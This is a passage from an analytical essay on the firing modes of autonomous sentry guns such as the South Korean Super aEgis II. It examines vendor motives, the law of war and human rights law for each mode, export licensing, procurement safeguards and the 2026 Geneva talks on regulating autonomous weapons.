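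A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers the last 2 km in about three seconds, so an operator could not usefully approve each shot. Bizhankook does not describe the gun's firing modes, but supervised automatic fire would be normal for this kind of weapon. If the UAE bought the gun, one of its air bases could have a South Korean gun that requires a password before firing at a person and another that fires at missiles by itself, and the UAE would have good reasons for both choices.

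Other South Korean companies have put guns on newer unmanned vehicles. Slijper lists a ground vehicle from Hanwha, which took over Samsung's sentry gun business, and a boat from LIG Nex1 with a machine gun on a remote mount. Slijper does not give the vehicles' firing modes or name any Gulf customer. These examples show that South Korean firms kept developing remotely operated guns after the Super aEgis II, but not whether foreign buyers influenced how those guns fire.

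### Other reasons to keep a person in control

A vendor might offer human confirmation even if no foreign customer asked for it. Its government could require it, the vendor could fear for its reputation, campaigners could pressure the vendor, or its software could be too unreliable to fire alone. These explanations overlap, but they predict different patterns of sales.

If home-government policy decided how much autonomy vendors offer, vendors from the same country would tend to build the same degree of human control into similar weapons. DefendTex and the French vehicle maker Arquus fit this pattern. Arquus told PAX that its policy of human control matched its understanding of the French army's. Israel fits less well, because IAI exported both the automatic Harpy and the Harop, whose operator can intervene. The degree of human control varied more with the target than with the seller's nationality.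 Governments can also use export licences to restrict a weapon, whatever its maker and buyer have agreed.

US policy only partly explains the Bullfrog's design. TechSpot notes that the Pentagon requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Making an operator press a button for every shot is one way to meet that requirement, but it is general enough that it could also permit supervised automatic fire in some situations.

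A vendor has its own reason to avoid mistakes, because they could damage its reputation. A company that had sold about thirty turrets could lose every future order after one widely reported killing, while a large government might recover from the scandal. The British firm QinetiQ told PAX that its policy forbids developing any system that can fire without human intervention. DoDAAM reportedly kept unsupervised automatic fire in its turret, though it could have removed the feature if it had cared mainly about its reputation.

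A survey by PAX, which co-founded the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, is the best available evidence of how arms firms explain their choices, but it is limited. In 2019 PAX wrote to 50 companies that were large or made relevant products. Eleven responded, and eight answered the questions. PAX classed four companies as "best practice" because they explained how they ensured human control, and 30 as "high concern". Companies with an acceptable policy had more reason to reply, so the answers probably make the industry look more cautious than it is.

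Even in the "best practice" group, some companies did not promise human confirmation. The Italian company Leonardo accepted either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, and the latter could include supervised automatic fire. Milrem, an Estonian maker of unmanned ground vehicles, said its autonomy was only for driving, though other companies supply its vehicles' weapons.

Among the eight, BAE Systems came closest to the market argument, saying it shared its customers' view that "there needs to be human input" when weapons use force. BAE sells to its own government and to foreign ones, and it did not say which customers it meant. Arquus cited the French authorities, and Singapore's ST Engineering cited the law. In the published answers, no company said that a foreign buyer had asked for a safeguard.

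PAX's survey lists DoDAAM, with the Super aEgis II as its relevant product, but includes no policy or statement from the company. Four years earlier, its engineer had told the BBC that every customer wanted safeguards, which would have been a helpful answer to campaigners' questions. DoDAAM may have ignored PAX's letter or never received it, so its silence is weak evidence about whether the engineer's claim was true.

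The campaign for a ban began publicly in 2013, too late to explain why companies first built confirmation into sentry guns. By then Samsung and Rafael had built guns that an operator fired, and DoDAAM had advertised its smaller aEgis with a setting that left firing to a control room. Campaigners may have had more effect on how companies talk, but company statements did not always move in their direction. In 2018 BAE told a German group that there should always be a "human in the loop" for lethal force, and a year later it told PAX only that there should be human "input".

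Unreliable software is the most convincing alternative explanation, and it is also part of the market argument. DoDAAM's customers reportedly asked for safeguards because the gun might make a mistake. According to SIPRI, technical problems and cost helped end the Western projects for automatic loitering weapons. In the model, poor software means a high *e*, which makes buyers prefer confirmation.

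That preference could therefore weaken as software improves. At the invented air base, the buyer would start to prefer automatic fire once *e*, the rate at which the gun fires on harmless people whom an operator would have spared, fell below one in 40,000. The gun's total error rate could still be much higher, because better software leaves mostly mistakes that the operator would miss too. A buyer could then switch to automatic fire because the operator was preventing so few shootings, even if the gun was still killing harmless people.

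## What the law of war and export licensing say about firing modes

A buyer that would lose little by killing a stranger has little reason of its own to keep a person in charge of the gun, so any protection for strangers has to come from the law. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, found no rule of international law that specifically restricted autonomy in weapons, and governments had still not agreed on one by late 2026. The general rules on killing still apply, but what they allow depends on where the gun stands and whether there is a war.

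### Two views of a gun that nobody watches

Boulanin and Verbruggen report that lawyers disagree about unsupervised automatic fire. Some hold it is always unlawful, because the gun can neither tell civilians from fighters nor judge proportionality. Others would allow it in areas, such as the DMZ, where nobody can reasonably expect civilians and the circumstances make force proportionate.

Both views start from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. It allows soldiers to shoot enemy fighters because of who they are, even if those fighters threaten nobody at that moment. But attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

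A commander can make some of these judgements in advance, so the gun's inability to make them does not settle whether its use is lawful. If a strip of land really contains no civilians, there are none to mistake for fighters and no civilian harm to weigh. Even lawyers who demand continuous human discretion accept cruise missiles, which can't recognize civilians either, provided that people limit where and for how long the missiles operate by themselves.

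An area without civilians can still contain wounded or surrendering fighters, whom the law also protects. Brehm (2019) writes in *Targeting people* that attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is not protected, and the turret's cameras often could not show whether it was.

It also becomes less safe to assume that an area is empty the longer the gun runs. Suppose one harmless person enters a border strip each year, at a random time. The chance of this happening in a given hour is about one in 8,800, but over 30 days it is about 8%. A commander who switches on automatic fire during an assault is relying on a much safer assumption than one who leaves it on for a month.

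Brehm accepts a version of this argument for tanks. If an automatic weapon works for a short time in a small area, its user can arguably presume that anything with the shape and heat of an enemy tank is a lawful target. She finds the presumption more troubling when the target is anything shaped like a human body, as it is for a sentry gun.

The lawyers Brehm cites disagree about how much a person must do once the weapon is on. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that programmers could set a threshold of doubt above which the machine holds its fire, an approach that could permit unsupervised fire in an empty strip. Lieblich and Benvenisti would rule out unsupervised fire. They reply that nobody can know in advance what will be reasonable, so a person must be able to change the decision as events unfold. Margulies would let a weapon work alone for limited periods if people checked and adjusted it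 frequently. Brehm concludes that people need active control over each attack, either continuously or through frequent checks.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to shoot legitimate targets but does not require them to, and Shany values the human ability to show more restraint than the law demands. A guard can let a lone, frightened conscript walk on, but a turret in automatic mode could do so only if someone had programmed it to and it recognized the situation. This is an argument for changing the law, since a soldier who shoots the conscript may have broken no rule.

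### A closed border strip

Supporters of automatic guns in the DMZ often treat a person's presence there as proof of hostility. Brehm quotes a Samsung engineer as saying, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." Her counterexamples include a North Korean soldier who walked across in June 2015 to defect, and a South Korean civilian who crossed in the other direction. The soldier is the harder case for supporters, because even software that distinguished perfectly between soldiers and civilians would have classed him as a soldier.

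It is doubtful that the law of war governs such a shooting. The Korean War ended in an armistice without a peace treaty, but Brehm argues that a border between states that are technically still at war does not automatically fall under the rules for combat. The default is human rights law, which also governs the police. It probably applies on an ordinary night, when there is no fighting and one person is walking south. South Korea would also find it hard to call the person a foreign enemy, because its courts treat North Koreans as its own nationals.

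A mistaken burst of fire would not change this. Brehm argues that an automatic gun on a peacetime border cannot start a war "on its own", because no person acting for the state has decided to wage one. The government therefore could not cite its own gun's shots as the start of a war and defend the killing under the looser rules of war. The other side might still shoot back, and the law of war would apply once real fighting began.

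The closest precedent is East Germany's border, where the country's rulers laid mines and set up "automatic-fire systems", which were fragmentation mines triggered by tripwires. The former head of the border troops argued that the mines were in military exclusion zones behind high fences and warning signs, and that people knew the danger. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless held in 2001 that the system flagrantly infringed human rights. It objected to the weapons' automatic and indiscriminate effect and to orders that treated everyone who crossed as a target.

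East Germany was trying to keep its own people in, which made its case much worse than that of a state guarding against armed infiltrators. The ruling still undermines the claim that fences and signs are enough to make automatic killing lawful. Someone who climbs a fence despite a warning has shown that they want to cross, which they could want for many reasons.

Brehm also writes that the Super aEgis II is deployed in the DMZ, while Boulanin and Verbruggen, who cite her on the law, say it never was. Her footnote refers only to DoDAAM's own product page, so her claim adds little evidence.

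### An air base or palace in peacetime

A soldier in battle can justify firing by showing that the target is an enemy fighter, but under human rights law a guard at a palace in peacetime must justify it by what the particular person is about to do. The European Court of Human Rights requires the guard to have good reason to believe that the person poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and lethal force must be absolutely necessary to stop that threat. Otherwise, the guard must hold fire, even if the person escapes as a result.

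Proportionality also has a different meaning here, because it weighs the harm to a person against the threat that person poses, not against military advantage. Brehm names airfields, palaces, power plants and even armouries as places where keeping intruders out could hardly justify an automatic killing zone. Guards may not kill a thief for climbing a palace wall at night, but they may kill him if he runs at a gardener with a knife.

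The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) tell officers to identify themselves and give a warning before firing, with time for a response, unless that would put someone at serious risk. The turret can speak a warning by itself, but it would break the law if it then fired because the person kept walking. Brehm cites European judgments about the ceasefire line in Cyprus in which soldiers still had to judge whether lethal force was necessary, even when someone ignored a warning, was suspected of having a weapon or wore an enemy uniform. DoDAAM's original sequence of detecting, warning and shooting leaves out that judgment.

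The turret's main benefit is that it keeps guards out of danger, but this also weakens their legal case for shooting. A guard at a gate may shoot in self-defence, but an operator in a distant control room is in no danger from a man at the fence and can claim only to be defending someone else. At an empty stretch of fence, there may be nobody to defend. When an intruder is on foot, there are usually minutes to send a patrol or lock a door, and each such alternative makes it harder to argue that a shot was absolutely necessary.

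Brehm concludes that outside combat, a person must actively take part in every use of force. This rules out unsupervised fire, and almost certainly supervised fire too, since an operator who merely doesn't intervene has not decided that the target threatens anyone's life. Human confirmation can be lawful, but only if the operator makes that decision; entering the password and giving the firing command is not enough. An operator who approves a shot at a burglar because the screen shows "a person inside the fence" is applying the rules of combat to law enforcement.

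Brehm leaves some room for automatic weapons. In a case about landmines around a Turkish security post, the European court accepted the aim of protecting the troops. It ruled against Turkey because a fence and warning signs had failed to keep out a boy following his sheep, who lost a leg. Brehm infers that a state using a weapon that anyone can trigger must effectively keep out everyone it is not allowed to kill. That is impossible at a busy air base because the staff are already inside. She also does not rule out a weapon that automatically times its shot at a hostage-taker whom people have already identified and are watching.

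The table applies Brehm's reasoning to the turret's three modes.

| Place and time | Main rules | Unsupervised fire | Supervised fire | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border strip during an assault | Law of war | Disputed | Lawful only with active, frequent checks | Lawful if the operator checks the target |
| Border strip on a quiet night | Probably human rights law | Unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | Lawful only against a threat to life |
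| Air base or palace in peacetime | Human rights law | Unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | Lawful only against a threat to life |
| Air base during a ground assault | Law of war | Very hard to defend with staff nearby | Lawful only with active, frequent checks | Lawful if the operator checks the target |

An air base can move between the last two rows. The UAE joined the war in Yemen in 2015, and Houthi missiles and drones struck Abu Dhabi in January 2022. Even during a war, lawyers disagree about whether soldiers may shoot an enemy fighter on sight far from the fighting, where they could arrest him. Someone has to notice which rules apply and change the gun's settings to match, which is difficult if nobody is watching the gun.

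These conclusions warrant some caution. Brehm is a critic of autonomous weapons who sees a preventive ban as a way of shaping the technology, and her most detailed cases come from a European court whose judgments bind neither South Korea nor the Gulf states. But the ban on arbitrary killing extends well beyond Europe, and both the UAE and Qatar have accepted the Arab Charter on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The basic answer for a palace in peacetime would therefore probably be the same, but a victim's family would be far less likely to get a court to rule that way.

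### South Korean licences and the Arms Trade Treaty

DoDAAM could not ship a turret without its government's permission. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export "strategic items", which include military goods. The Defense Acquisition Program Act adds controls for products that the government has designated as defence materials. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), an agency under the defence ministry, licenses exports of military goods. DAPA also promotes South Korean arms abroad and has discussed the CIWS-II naval gun with the Emirates, so it has an interest in approving sales.

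An exporter normally has to submit an undertaking in which the end user states who will use the weapon and for what purpose, and promises not to pass it on without consent. These undertakings are designed mainly to keep weapons from reaching anyone else. A Gulf air force that switched its turret to automatic fire would still be the approved user, guarding the approved base.

South Korea's control list largely follows that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 exporting states. The Wassenaar list classifies guns by type and calibre and also covers gun-laying equipment and weapon control systems, but it does not distinguish them by whether a person approves each shot. A turret therefore needs the same kind of licence whether it is locked to require human confirmation or set to fire unsupervised. DAPA could still ask about the firing mode or attach a condition, but its individual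 decisions are not public.

The Arms Trade Treaty sets minimum standards for such decisions. It took effect for South Korea in February 2017, after the reported Gulf deliveries, so it did not govern them. It would apply to a similar sale now, even if the buyer had not joined. Its categories include light weapons, a term that usually covers heavy machine guns. It is less clear whether the treaty covers a mount sold without its gun, because it covers parts only if they are exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble a complete weapon.

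Article 6 forbids an export if the government knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed at civilians. If that ban does not apply, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the arms could be used for serious violations of the law of war or human rights law. It must refuse the licence if it still finds an "overriding" risk after considering measures to reduce that risk.

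Neither article mentions autonomy or firing modes. A licensing officer could still consider firing modes in the Article 7 assessment by treating automatic fire as a risk and a lock as a way to reduce it. But the treaty's test concerns serious violations, and one mistaken shooting might not qualify. A buyer's plan to let the gun shoot everyone who crossed a civilian fence would be much stronger grounds for refusal. The officer would have to know about the plan, though, and a form with no question about firing modes is unlikely to reveal it.

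### Changing the mode after delivery

South Korea could make a locked firing mode a condition of the licence and have the buyer promise to keep it, but that promise would be difficult to enforce. Some exporting countries, including Germany and Switzerland, send inspectors to check that buyers still have certain weapons. Inspectors can easily count guns, but turrets with different settings look the same, and a buyer can change the setting back before a visit.

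DoDAAM could add a technical lock by leaving the automatic-fire code out of exported turrets or by making the gun accept only software with the company's digital signature. A government that bought the gun could still replace the control computer or wire a new one to the trigger, but this would take engineers and time, and the buyer would probably lose maintenance support. A lock would therefore be most useful against careless or impulsive changes.

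If automatic fire needed new software from DoDAAM, the South Korean government would get a second chance to object, because the Wassenaar list also covers software specially designed for military equipment. A code that unlocks a feature already in the gun is easier to overlook, and an engineer could send it by email.

DoDAAM may not have wanted a permanent lock. Brehm quotes the BBC's 2015 article, in which the company's engineers regarded the need for human intervention as "a temporary state" and were working on "increasing the gun's automatic functionality". A seller with that plan would want its customers to be able to change the mode later. The seller could make the mode hard to change, and the licensing state could make the buyer promise not to change it, but neither could reliably stop a determined government from doing so.

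### What a buyer can put in the contract

The buyer has more influence over the firing mode before it signs the contract than the licensing state has afterwards. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), a SIPRI study of military AI in general, recommends that armed forces set explicit, testable requirements before they invite offers. The contract then fixes what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for failures. SIPRI (2026) also describes procurement as the stage when buyers specify how people and machines will interact.

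Applied to a sentry gun, their advice could produce terms like these:

- The delivered gun has only the firing modes named in the contract.
- It returns to human confirmation after a restart, a power cut or a lost data link.
- Changing the mode takes two people, one of them from outside the unit that operates the gun.
- The gun keeps a record of every mode change, alert, approval and shot that its operators cannot erase.
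- The supplier may not install an update until the buyer has repeated the safety tests.

The contract should also state an acceptable error rate, but buyers can easily ask for a lower rate than anyone can prove. If a gun makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, there is 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate under one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. At the invented air base, automatic fire became worthwhile for the buyer at one wrongful shooting per 40,000 harmless people. Proving that rate would take about 120,000 flawless trials, which is about as many people as the gun detected there in six years. Recordings could supply some of these trials, but repeated pictures of the same guard on the same path would not count as independent.

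Goussac and Boulanin warn buyers not to accept a supplier's assurances without an independent way to test them. The US Department of Defense has called for standard contract terms on independent testing and on monitoring performance after delivery. In November 2025 Britain began piloting the AI Model Arena, which tests models against the defence ministry's benchmarks. A smaller state could hire an outside evaluator, though it would need the supplier's permission to examine the software, which the contract should also include.

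Many buyers must also by law examine a weapon before they use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". South Korea, the UAE and Qatar are all parties to the protocol. This review is the only existing procedure that naturally covers firing modes, because it considers the circumstances of use. A reviewer could approve firing with human confirmation everywhere, allow supervised fire only during an assault, and reject unsupervised fire.

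Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol does not define "new", so it is unclear when changed software needs another review. A state could approve a turret that needs human confirmation to fire, unlock automatic fire three years later and argue that it still had the same weapon. States rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Gulf buyer conducted one.

Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and a buyer can specify automatic fire as precisely as it can specify safeguards. Goussac and Boulanin add that close cooperation with suppliers may let industry shape what armies ask for. DoDAAM's customers reportedly asked for safeguards later. A buyer that includes them in its original requirements doesn't have to rely on noticing the need for them during a demonstration.

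### The 2026 Geneva decision

The talks that governments began in 2013 take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* describes a joint appeal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and International Committee of the Red Cross President Mirjana Spoljaric for states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026.

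States missed that target. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to start developing rules, but the decision itself does not restrict any gun. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries have two years to suggest regulations, which could be binding or optional. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

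Any future rules will need to define an autonomous weapon, and the wording matters for a turret with several modes. Peys (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*, defines it as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, starts strikes by itself in response to its sensors and a general "target profile". Like the definition in *Warfare*, this covers the turret only in its two automatic modes. A ban using this definition would forbid a commander to use automatic fire, but a company could argue that it may still sell a gun with automatic fire as an option.

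The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* uses the term for weapons *capable* of attacking without separate human authorization each time. That definition would cover the turret whatever its setting, as well as the guns that protect ships from missiles. Dozens of countries own such guns and will not give them up, so a rule based on capability would probably have to be limited to weapons that target people. Guterres and Spoljaric called such targeting "a moral line that we must not cross".

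Rules that cover a turret with configurable firing modes would have to forbid automatic fire at people and require makers to leave that mode out or lock it. They would also have to treat an unlocking code or a software update as a new transfer, and require exporting states to check the mode before licensing a sale. A gun that fires automatically at drones would need a separate lock to prevent it from firing automatically at people. Inspectors would need access to the gun's records because they could not see the setting from outside.

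The rules would also have to apply in peacetime. Brehm notes that talks under the convention concern weapons as means of warfare, whereas a turret at a palace or an airfield may only ever be used against burglars and trespassers. If a treaty covered only armed conflict, protecting those people would be left to human rights law. That law already forbids most of what the automatic modes would do to them, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for inspecting the gun.
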